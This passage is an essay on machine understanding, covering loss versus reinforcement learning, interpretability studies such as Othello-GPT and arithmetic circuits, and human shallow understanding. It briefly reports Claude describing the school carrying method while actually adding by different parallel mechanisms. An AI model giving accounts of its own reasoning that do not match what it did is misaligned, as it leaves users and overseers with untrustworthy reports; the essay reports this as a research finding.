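Since 2024, developers have improved models a great deal without making them better at predicting text. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely, and they let the model reason at length before it answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 and scored 137. That is higher than GPT-4o, so better prediction probably helped, but lower than the two reasoning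 models, o1 and o3.

It is unclear how much of this gain is new understanding. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, holds that the intelligence comes mainly from training a good predictor, and that other methods mostly make use of it. On this view, o3 has much the same competence as GPT-4o but performs better. Kaplan's figures don't refute this, because they measure loss before reinforcement learning and so can't show what it adds. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open reasoning models whose base models predict equally well, capability still rises about 52% as fast as it does among the best open models. This also fits either view, because developers might be adding understanding or getting better at drawing it out.

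Letting a model write out its steps can change the size at which an ability appears. Wei and colleagues list GPT-3's four- and five-digit addition as emerging at 175 billion weights. They also describe models that other researchers trained to write down intermediate results, which helped with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million weights. Those models had extra training on the task, so the comparison isn't direct, but it shows that a failure at one size may reflect how the model has to answer.

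Longer reasoning also gives a model a chance to correct itself. If its accuracy per step starts at 0.90 and it then finds and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, that accuracy rises to 0.99. Its accuracy on ten-step answers rises from 0.35 to 0.90, matching the much better model in the table. Dr Benchmark would probably call that deeper understanding, while Dr Decode would ask whether checking changed anything except the number of slips.

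### Does better prediction mean better understanding?

Loss is a useful guide to what a model can do, especially among models trained on the same text in the same way. But a smooth fall in loss doesn't imply smooth growth in understanding. Learning a rule for a rare kind of problem barely changes the average loss. A model can also lower its loss by getting slightly better at many common phrases without learning any new rule.

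The losses of Zhao's 80 retrained copies formed a single smooth cluster on the training text but split into separate groups on the exam questions. Anyone who looked only at the training losses would have thought the copies were much the same.

Equal falls in loss may not bring equal gains in understanding either. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation data and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Text is partly unpredictable, so loss cannot fall below some floor. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the measure's problems. If the floor were 0.60, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of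 the avoidable loss, while an equal fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. Even if we knew the floor, loss would measure only prediction, and we would still need to test separately whether a model that predicts sums better has learned to carry digits.

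## Can levels of understanding be read from a model's internal mechanisms?

Researchers can sometimes tell whether a model carries digits by tracing what happens inside it as it adds, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz use results from this approach to describe three tiers of machine understanding. Both also worked on the study that found an accurate map inside the taxi network.

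They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in seeing connections. Each tier involves a different kind of connection:

1. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing. A model has it if a single feature responds to all of them.
2. State-of-the-world understanding connects features to each other as facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist. In its more demanding form, the model also updates its record of the facts as a situation changes.
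3. Principled understanding connects separate facts to a rule behind them. A model has it if a compact circuit has replaced the stored facts.

### One feature for many appearances

A text can refer to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as the orange bridge in San Francisco, or in Japanese. A model that treats these references alike will better predict what follows. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the bridge in the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. Beckmann and Queloz use this feature as their main example of conceptual understanding.

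Such features are hard to find because a single unit usually seems to contribute to many of them. Templeton's team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-encodes the activity of one layer using a much larger set of units and then reconstructs the original. Training penalises the autoencoder for having many units active at once, so it tends to represent each input with only a few, and each of these often corresponds to something a person can recognise.

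A feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge might represent famous landmarks in general, so the team checked that only this bridge produced the feature's strongest activity. They then amplified the feature, and the altered model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when someone asked it for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that it affects what the model writes, which decoding alone can't show. But a feature that merely made the words "Golden Gate Bridge" more likely would pass the same test. A model that has the concept should also draw the right conclusions from it. The evidence would be stronger if researchers replaced the feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge and the model then placed the bridge in New York.

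Beckmann and Queloz agree that a concept needs connections to other concepts. They argue that some of a transformer's layers supply these connections, so that an active "cat" feature also activates "mammal" and "furriness". They cite experiments that located factual recall in these layers, but their step-by-step account of the mechanism uses an idealised example.

Sparse autoencoders can also mislead. Heap and colleagues used them to find interpretable features in transformers with random weights. An untrained network has no concepts, so a sensible label isn't enough to show that a feature is a concept. The bridge feature is also specific and affects the output, but there is weaker evidence that it has the connections a concept would have.

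### A board inferred from moves

The best-known evidence for state-of-the-world understanding comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but you have to follow every capture to work out the colours.

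*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model saw each move only as a symbol for the square played, and had to predict the next move. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A second version, trained without games that begin with one particular opening move (a quarter of all possible games), still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

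The team then trained probes to read the state of each square from the network's activity. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activity levels, were wrong at least 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained. But neither kind of probe can show that the network uses this information about the board.

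To find out, Li and colleagues changed the network's activity until a probe indicated a different colour for one disc. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against those moves, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position before the edit and 0.12 after. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards provide the strongest evidence, because the network could not have learned the right moves from games that reached them.

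The failure of the linear probes turned out to reflect the question the researchers had asked. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes got up to 99.6% of squares right. Suppose m is +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's, while t is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The colour of a disc is then given by

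colour = m × t,

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read m, but it can't multiply m by t. With the right directions, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single vector at each layer, which reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023) also found a linear representation that steered the network's choices, and reported that its role depends on the layer and the model's size. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) found that larger language models with different designs formed very similar internal representations of the board.

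### Is the board really a representation?

A reviewer of Beckmann and Queloz's paper suggested a comparison with climate models. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a suitable program could find them in its simulated winds. Nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams, so the comparison is meant to cast doubt on the claim that Othello-GPT understands the board.

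The final version of the paper gives three replies: the board is easy to read with linear probes, its internal layout resembles a real board, and editing it changes the predicted moves. The evidence about the layout is preliminary. Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, but didn't test whether the network uses this arrangement. Li's team also found a grid, though a more jumbled one, when they probed an untrained network.

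The edits are the best evidence that the network uses the board, but they don't fully answer the sceptic, because moving a simulated jet stream would also change the simulated rain. A better reply may be that programmers give the climate model equations for air, and jet streams follow from those equations, whereas Othello-GPT had to infer the board from moves alone. That makes it more natural to describe its internal board as a record of something outside the network.

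Othello-GPT doesn't seem to rely on this record alone. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are empty, simpler cues may be enough to find the legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz take this to suggest that models switch from tracking the world to using shortcuts when shortcuts work. But when Nanda's team edited the network's record of the board in 1,000 late positions, its predictions still followed the edits, so it probably uses both methods at once.

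### How language models add

Beckmann and Queloz rely most on a small network that learned clock arithmetic as their example of principled understanding. The network first memorised answers, then developed a circuit that calculated them using rotations. But it did only this one task, and language models seem to handle ordinary addition less neatly.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. It used several mechanisms at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, another computed that it ends in 5, and a third computed that its last two digits are 95. The estimate doesn't need to be precise, because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. Between 88 and 97, that number is 95.

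When asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. This correctly explains why the sum is 95, so it would count in Claude's favour on Hills's account of understanding-why. But it isn't the method Claude used. Claude probably learned the explanation from people's writing, and the method it used from predicting the answers to sums. We can't use its explanation to decide whether its arithmetic is principled.

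Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four open language models, mainly Llama3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A linear probe could read the right answer from the second half of Llama's layers. This showed where the answer appeared but not how the model produced it, so they replaced the activity of individual units with activity from other arithmetic prompts. Only about 200 units in each of these layers mattered much for a given operation.

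About 91% of these units followed simple patterns that the team could name. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others were active when the first number was even. Each unit slightly raised the scores of certain answers. If one unit raises the scores of results from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of results that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both. Further units can then lift 158 above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rough rules with no overall procedure.

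To test the idea, they disabled all the units of one type, such as those for sums whose first number is even. Accuracy, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fitted the pattern and by less on other sums. Most answers were still correct because other heuristics supported them. When they disabled the units from several heuristics that fitted a particular sum, accuracy fell much further.

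Llama isn't using a lookup table, since roughly 3,200 units do most of the computation for about 500,000 possible additions. That total covers whole numbers with results up to 1,000, which the model handles as single tokens. The procedure is still unreliable, because the model makes mistakes. Sums it got wrong matched slightly more heuristics than sums it got right, but those heuristics supported the right answer less strongly.

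Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more orderly mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that winds around as it advances, and suggest that the models add by rotating along it. This resembles the rotation circuit in the small network. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such periodic patterns but think they are only part of the mechanism.

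These findings may be compatible. A rule about last digits repeats every ten numbers, just as a position on a circle does, and a rule about size corresponds to distance along the helix. Parallel checks can also look like unrelated heuristics even when together they carry out a single procedure. An ordinary adding circuit in a computer consists of many simple operations, none of which adds the full numbers on its own. But such a circuit gets every sum within its range right, and the language models don't. These models have probably learned some real structure in arithmetic, but not one compact rule that replaces all the others.

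Researchers at the University of Chicago found that models trained in standard ways got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right. They traced the failure to the models' inability to store and retrieve intermediate results, and concluded that neither more training nor a larger model would fix it.

### Shallow and deep mechanisms together

A transformer's design makes it easy to combine mechanisms like these. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the last step turns the total into a score for every possible token. If n mechanisms contribute, the score for an answer c is roughly

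s(c) = s₁(c) + s₂(c) + … + sₙ(c).

Each mechanism can work without information about the others. When a model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, one mechanism can respond to "sport" by raising the scores of all sports, while another responds to the name by raising the score of "basketball" and lowering the rest.

Training also puts little pressure on a model to discard a shallow mechanism that still helps. In the clock-arithmetic network, weight decay removed the memorised answers once the circuit worked. Nikankin's team found no such replacement in Pythia-6.9B. From the earliest checkpoint where the model did arithmetic well, heuristics produced most of its right answers, and it gradually acquired more heuristics.

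A model's answer sometimes depends on a shallow mechanism even when the model also has a circuit for the relevant principle. Two teams that Beckmann and Queloz cite found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, alongside mechanisms that respond to whether its content is plausible. A model was less willing to accept a valid argument that led from apples to "institutions" than one that led from apples to fruits, although this difference is irrelevant to validity.

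Merullo and colleagues measured how much small changes to weights throughout a model raised its loss across many inputs. Some weights mattered for almost all inputs, and others only for particular ones. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts, but left logical reasoning largely intact.

So a model may not have a single tier of understanding, even within one subject. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate with exact information about digits, and the argument about apples engages both a logical circuit and a sense of what is plausible. It makes more sense to assign tiers to mechanisms and then ask how much each contributes to an answer.

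### Are the tiers a hierarchy?

Beckmann and Queloz present the tiers as building on each other, from concepts to facts to principles. Some of their examples don't fit this order. An induction head, which copies from earlier text, replaces a huge number of separate associations between tokens, so it seems to meet the criterion for principled understanding. But few people would rank this copying above knowing where the Golden Gate Bridge is.

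Othello-GPT raises the opposite problem, because its accurate record of the board does not prove that it uses the principle by which discs change colour. Nikankin and colleagues cite concurrent work that found many separate heuristics in the network, so a good record of the facts can rest on a patchwork of rules. One heuristic applies when someone has played at A4 and the next two squares in that row are occupied. It marks those two squares and the one after them as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

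The distinction between concepts and facts is also unclear. Beckmann and Queloz count the link from "cat" to "mammal" as part of the concept, and the link from the Golden Gate Bridge to San Francisco as a fact about the world. But by their account, the same layers store both kinds of link in much the same way. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether the distinction is sharp. If the distinction depends on what the links are about, examining the mechanism alone can't reveal it.

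The tiers work better as three separate questions about a particular subject than as successive levels. A model may have a good concept of a bridge, a poor record of where a character in a story put a key, and a reliable circuit for comparing two numbers.

### From small networks to large ones

The clearest results come from small networks with a single task. Othello has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the moves fully determine the board. The situations that people describe to chatbots, by contrast, are open-ended and often partly hidden. Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that a model's internal representation of the board doesn't depend on one design, but the evidence from larger models is still limited to Othello.

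Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison. Language models seem to use rotation as the small network does, but not its single compact circuit. The large models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so today's leading models may add differently. Researchers found the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a commercial model, so the evidence for conceptual understanding depends less on toy examples than the evidence for the other tiers does.

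### A more cautious final version

The first version of Beckmann and Queloz's paper concluded that language models show forms of understanding, and that the debate should move from whether they understand to how their "strange minds" work. The final version keeps the tiers and much of the evidence for them, but qualifies the top tier. It distinguishes crystallized understanding, a principle fixed in the weights during training, from fluid understanding, the ability to discover a new principle while solving an unfamiliar problem. The clock-arithmetic circuit is evidence only of the crystallized kind. Researchers test for the fluid kind with puzzles in which a system must work out a new rule from a few examples.

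The final version also gives more weight to trust. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. A language model's good answers may come from such a principle or from many heuristics, and broad success on tests doesn't show which. They conclude that a model's understanding doesn't justify the trust we would place in a mind that relies on a few unifying principles.

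This seems right for unfamiliar cases but too strong for familiar ones. Someone who has checked a model on all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers has good reason to trust it with two-digit addition, whatever mechanisms it uses. They have much less reason to trust it with ten-digit addition, unless they know that it has a circuit for carrying and that other mechanisms don't outweigh that circuit.

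## How deep is ordinary human understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz contrast language models with a mind that relies on a few unifying principles. People often don't understand everyday things that way either, and they tend not to notice.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how the participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these things, answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) reports that people lowered their ratings sharply at each stage, and that their own ignorance often shocked them. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion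 of explanatory depth. People judged much more accurately how well they knew capital cities, film plots or recipes, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence.

One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing its mechanism. As *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People also rarely have to explain mechanisms, so they rarely find out that they can't.

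Later experiments replicated the drop in ratings but raised doubts about what it measures. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain one device also lowered their ratings of how well they understood devices they hadn't explained. In one experiment, ratings fell by 0.36 points for the explained device and 0.44 for the others. They also fell by 0.19 among people who had only copied out a description of a bedroom. So part of the drop doesn't come from explaining, and the rest may be a general loss of confidence. Testing people directly is a better way to find out how much they understand.

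*The science of cycology* (Lawson, 2006) tested how well people understand bicycles. Lawson gave 81 people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. In 44% of cases, the drawing had a fault that would seriously impair a real bicycle. Many people ran the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing wasn't the main problem, since 40% also made a mistake when they only had to pick the right picture out of four. Among 68 cycling enthusiasts, only 9% made a drawing error.

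Most of the non-experts rarely or never cycled, but nearly all non-experts in Lawson's studies had learned how. They could use a bicycle without knowing how pedalling moves it, whereas some language models can define a concept but misapply it. When Lawson let another group of non-experts look at a real bicycle while they drew, only 16% made an error. This group could work out the mechanism from the bicycle instead of having to remember it.

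### Good enough for the conversation

People's understanding of their own language is also less thorough than it seems. Take the sentence "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods." Most readers first assume that Bill hunted the deer, then reach "ran" and have to reinterpret the sentence. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence. The corrected reading leaves open what Bill hunted.

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, showed students garden-path sentences such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods", one word at a time, and asked questions such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The students wrongly said yes 44% of the time. Some may have inferred that a man hunting near a deer was hunting that deer. To allow for this, the team also used sentences such as "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the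 woods", and 21% of the answers were still yes. When other students read whole sentences at their own pace, the figures were 29% and 11%. Students who gave the wrong answer to the garden-path sentences rated their confidence at about 3.2 out of 4, so they probably weren't guessing.

Fernanda Ferreira, one of the team, and other colleagues concluded that people build only "good enough" representations of a sentence for the task at hand. *The 'Good Enough' Approach to Language Comprehension* (Ferreira and Patson, 2007) adds evidence that people sometimes use simple heuristics instead of working out the meaning from the grammar. But Slattery et al. (2013) found that readers of garden-path sentences do build the correct structure but fail to discard the earlier one, much as the clock-arithmetic network kept memorised answers after it had formed a rule. On this account, the students' grasp of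 grammar was sound, and their mistakes came from the earlier structure.

People can also miss an error they have the knowledge to correct. If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this error, known as the Moses illusion, in 1981. It occurs when the wrong word is similar to the right one. In an example from *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), people often fail to object to a question that calls the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat, but are more likely to object if it calls him a mouse. This suggests that readers check only whether a word roughly matches what they remember.

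### Elms, beeches and arthritis

Hilary Putnam argues in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975) that a person can have a concept while understanding it poorly. Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech and knows only that both are large trees that lose their leaves. Even so, his word "elm" refers to elms and not to beeches. If he pointed at a beech and called it an elm, he would be wrong, because other people can tell the trees apart and everyone else relies on them when using the words. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour.

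Tyler Burge extended the idea from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). Burge imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and knows a lot about it, but comes to believe that it has spread to the thigh. This is impossible, because arthritis affects only joints. When the doctor says so, the patient accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with the thigh. Burge concludes that the patient had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body and experiences, growing up in a community where doctors also use "arthritis" for certain pains in the thigh. There the belief could be true, but it would be about a different condition. What the patient thinks therefore depends partly on how other people use the word.

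The patient treats the doctor as knowing better what arthritis is, which helps make it plausible that they share a concept. Critics reply that the patient has a private concept that covers thighs and is wrong only about the word. But a patient with such a concept could have told the doctor, "That's what I meant by it," instead of deferring.

Neither case shows that partly grasping a concept is enough to understand the thing itself. Putnam can think about elms but doesn't understand them well, and Burge describes the patient's understanding as incomplete. These arguments could show at most that an AI system with a poor grasp of arthritis can still have the concept.

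### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

Comparing AI systems with people is misleading if it assumes that people make no mistakes. Comparing only their scores is also misleading, because equal scores can come from different errors. Suppose a person and a model each get 70 out of 100 questions right. If their errors are unrelated, we would expect them both to miss about 9 of the same questions. If the same questions are hard for both, they could miss the same 30. Shared errors would be better evidence that the two handle the subject in a similar way.

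In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) looked for errors in logic that people and language models share. People reason better when the content of an argument supports the right answer, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, "All roses are plants; some plants are red; so some roses are red" is invalid, but people are more likely to accept it than an argument of the same form that concludes that some roses are cacti. The team gave newly written problems to people and to several language models. Both judged arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. They also tended to find the same individual arguments hard, and the models were less confident about arguments that people took longer to judge.

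The errors were less alike on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. People often choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21.

Lampinen's team required everyone to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, people didn't do significantly better than that. The slowest 15% did, but only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people, and they also did better on realistic rules. When people went wrong, they tended to choose the two cards named in the rule. The models made this mistake less often, but more often chose a card like the F, which can't break the rule. This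 difference is uncertain, because scoring the models' answers another way made their errors look more human in some cases.

Even when models make the same errors as people, the cause may differ. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have copied people's bad reasoning from the training text. Alternatively, people and models may both have learned to rely on what is believable because doing so usually works. Only the second explanation would mean that the models had arrived at a human-like way of reasoning for themselves.

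Other studies found less similarity. *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) gave seven models twelve puzzles that people often get wrong, ten times each. GPT-3.5 gave the typical human wrong answer 22% of the time and other wrong answers 44% of the time. GPT-4's figures were 4% and 15%. The models also often changed their answer to a puzzle when asked it again. Psychologists usually ask a person such a puzzle only once, so there is no human figure to compare this with. *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (2023) tested four models on sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until you try to say what it means. None of the models was consistently fooled the way people are.

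Making the same mistake as people can even be a sign of progress in a model. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used questions like the one about Moses, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid. The church is in Barcelona, but one version of GPT-3 fell for such questions 72% of the time. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe research in which smaller models mostly gave odd answers to trick questions like these, larger ones mostly gave the wrong answer that people tend to give, and GPT-4 was overwhelmingly correct. A model has to know who designed the church to answer "Gaudí", so falling for the trick takes more knowledge than giving an odd answer.

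All these comparisons used models from 2023 or earlier. Today's models are much more accurate, and their remaining errors may follow a different pattern.

### Should partial understanding count for AI too?

Some researchers doubt that language models really reason, because the models use simple heuristics and do better with common numbers. Lampinen and colleagues reply that people also rely on heuristics and do better with familiar material, and suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models. We can extend this reply to understanding. We say that people understand sentences, machines and diseases even though their grasp is patchy and sometimes wrong. If a model's grasp is no worse, it seems unfair to demand more of the model.

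I think this works against a sceptic who objects only that the model's understanding is incomplete or relies on shortcuts. A sceptic could give a better reply, that people also have abilities that make up for the gaps in their understanding.

The difference between people and models can't simply be that only people correct themselves. People drew better bicycles with a real one in front of them, and those who spent longer on Wason's puzzle did better, but models can also use outside information and check their reasoning.

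The zipper experiments suggest that people also lack reliable insight into their own understanding. Models may have a similar problem. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing, then learned the correct answer and explained their reasoning. In 603 sessions, they blamed the text or the set-up only four times. But the model that described its bias most fluently also showed that bias most strongly. The researchers didn't test whether explaining the error helped a model on its next attempt.

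A clearer difference is how long a correction lasts. Burge's patient can remember what the doctor said, but a model with frozen weights may accept a correction in one conversation and repeat the mistake in the next, unless its developers retrain it or the product stores the correction.

Human failures aren't always easy to foresee, since psychologists had to run experiments to discover that people can't draw bicycles, but many follow known patterns. The Moses illusion depends on similar words, and content effects depend on what people find believable. Many of the models' wrong answers in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study followed no such pattern. This makes it harder to know which of a model's answers to check, though it doesn't make the model's understanding worse than a person's, since GPT-4 got most of the puzzles right.

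Deference is harder to judge. A chatbot can usually list the differences between elm and beech leaves, so it has more information about them than Putnam had. If sharing the concept only requires using "elm" in a way that derives from expert use, a model trained on people's writing probably qualifies. If it also requires intending to use the word as the experts do, the answer depends on whether models have intentions, which philosophers dispute.

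Deference to experts also limits how far we can extend our tolerance of people's partial understanding to AI systems. The patient's mistake about arthritis does little harm because a doctor is there to correct it. When someone asks a chatbot whether the pain in their thigh could be arthritis, the chatbot takes the doctor's place, so it needs to understand arthritis better than a patient does.

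## What would a fair test of a non-human system look like?

Comparing a chatbot with a patient or a doctor requires tests that are fair to both. Psychologists who study animals have worked on this problem for over a century. One of their oldest rules is Morgan's canon, set out by the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan in 1894. Under this rule, researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan knew that the dog had found the trick by accident and slowly got better at it, although the result looked like insight.

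In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) propose that AI researchers borrow methods from comparative cognition to avoid two opposite mistakes. One is to credit a system with an ability it lacks, as people did in the 1900s with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from his owner. The other is to miss an ability it has. Early studies, for example, concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward. Later research found that the container was distracting them, and other tests now suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

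In the mirror test, researchers mark an animal where it can see the mark only in a mirror, then watch whether the animal tries to remove it. An animal that ignores the mark may not recognise itself, or it may recognise itself and not care.

Morgan's canon guards only against the first mistake, and it is hard to apply to language models. Reciting a long document from memory is hard for a person but may be one of the simpler things a language model does, so it isn't obvious which abilities count as "lower". The canon also doesn't correct a bias that the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which combines a human-centred definition of an ability with an exaggerated picture of how well people perform. People's own understanding is often shallow, so most people might fail a standard based on an idealised person.

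### Two ways to be unfair

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, which is judging a non-human system by human standards without justifying their use. One form, "auxiliary oversight", is the assumption that a model lacks a competence whenever it fails a test of it. They think AI researchers are rightly suspicious of good scores but not equally suspicious of bad ones.

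"Mechanistic chauvinism" is the assumption that a model which succeeds in a non-human way has no real competence. Suppose a model learns a general method of addition that differs from the one people use. Millière and Rathkopf say the model can still add, because competence depends on whether the method is general and flexible. A lookup table of sums does not meet that standard.

Mechanisms still matter. A model that adds with a collection of rough rules may fail on longer numbers, and that is a good reason to doubt its competence. But the chauvinist is wrong to count a difference from people as a defect in itself.

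### What can hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor, meaning something that lowers performance without being part of the competence under test.

Task demands are things a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of sums such as 100100100 + 999999. A language model receives the digits in chunks, which may not line up between the two numbers. When researchers reduce this problem, models do much better at arithmetic.

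A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation while answering. Writing out steps helps it, much as pen and paper can help a student solve a problem they can't do in their head. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), the strongest reasoning models beat the human baseline at understanding deliberately confusing code, but their performance dropped sharply when they had to answer in few tokens.

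A model can also use extra computation without writing anything. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few repetitions but correctly favoured "glow sticks" after more. The weights were the same each time, so the first answer alone would have been poor evidence about what the model could do. But extra computation can also replace understanding. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move without understanding anything about strategy.

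The third factor is interference between mechanisms. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. The clearest case in a machine is the clock-arithmetic network, whose memorised answers overrode a working rule.

### Asking a model about grammar

Researchers can test whether a model distinguishes "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied" in two ways. They can ask it which sentence is better, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. If a model gives "has" a probability of 3% after "Every child" and "have" 0.2%, and gives the remaining tokens the same probabilities in both sentences, then it gives the grammatical sentence fifteen times the probability of the other, whether or not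 it can answer a question about grammar.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared the two methods on 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In the question version, the model had to answer "1" or "2", and they gave each pair in both orders so that always answering "1" would score 50%. Models generally did better on the probability comparison. Two families, Pythia and OLMo, scored little above 50% on the question version.

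Hu and Frank expected the question to handicap weaker models more, as difficult instructions do with young children. They measured the gap between the methods in log odds,

gap = ln[a / (1 − a)] − ln[b / (1 − b)],

where a is the accuracy from probabilities and b is the accuracy from questions. If a small model scores 80% and 50%, the gap is 1.39. If a large one scores 90% and 80%, it is 0.81. The gap did tend to shrink as models got larger, although the effect for grammar was only just statistically significant and the gap stayed fairly flat in Pythia and OLMo. They found a similar pattern when they asked models to predict a word instead of measuring the prediction directly.

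Some linguists object that comparing probabilities is unfair to people, because nobody can take the same measurement from a person. They also say that a sentence is either grammatical or not, whereas this method only ranks two sentences. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) replies that the ranking still shows what a model is sensitive to, and that the strength of its preferences matches people's judgments. The objection is a good reason not to compare a model's probability score with a person's exam score, but it doesn't show that the model can't tell the sentences apart.

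Whether a demand is auxiliary also depends on what the test is meant to measure. Answering questions about grammar is an auxiliary demand in a test of sensitivity to grammar, but it is part of what should be tested if someone wants a chatbot to correct their essay and explain the corrections.

### Nested sentences

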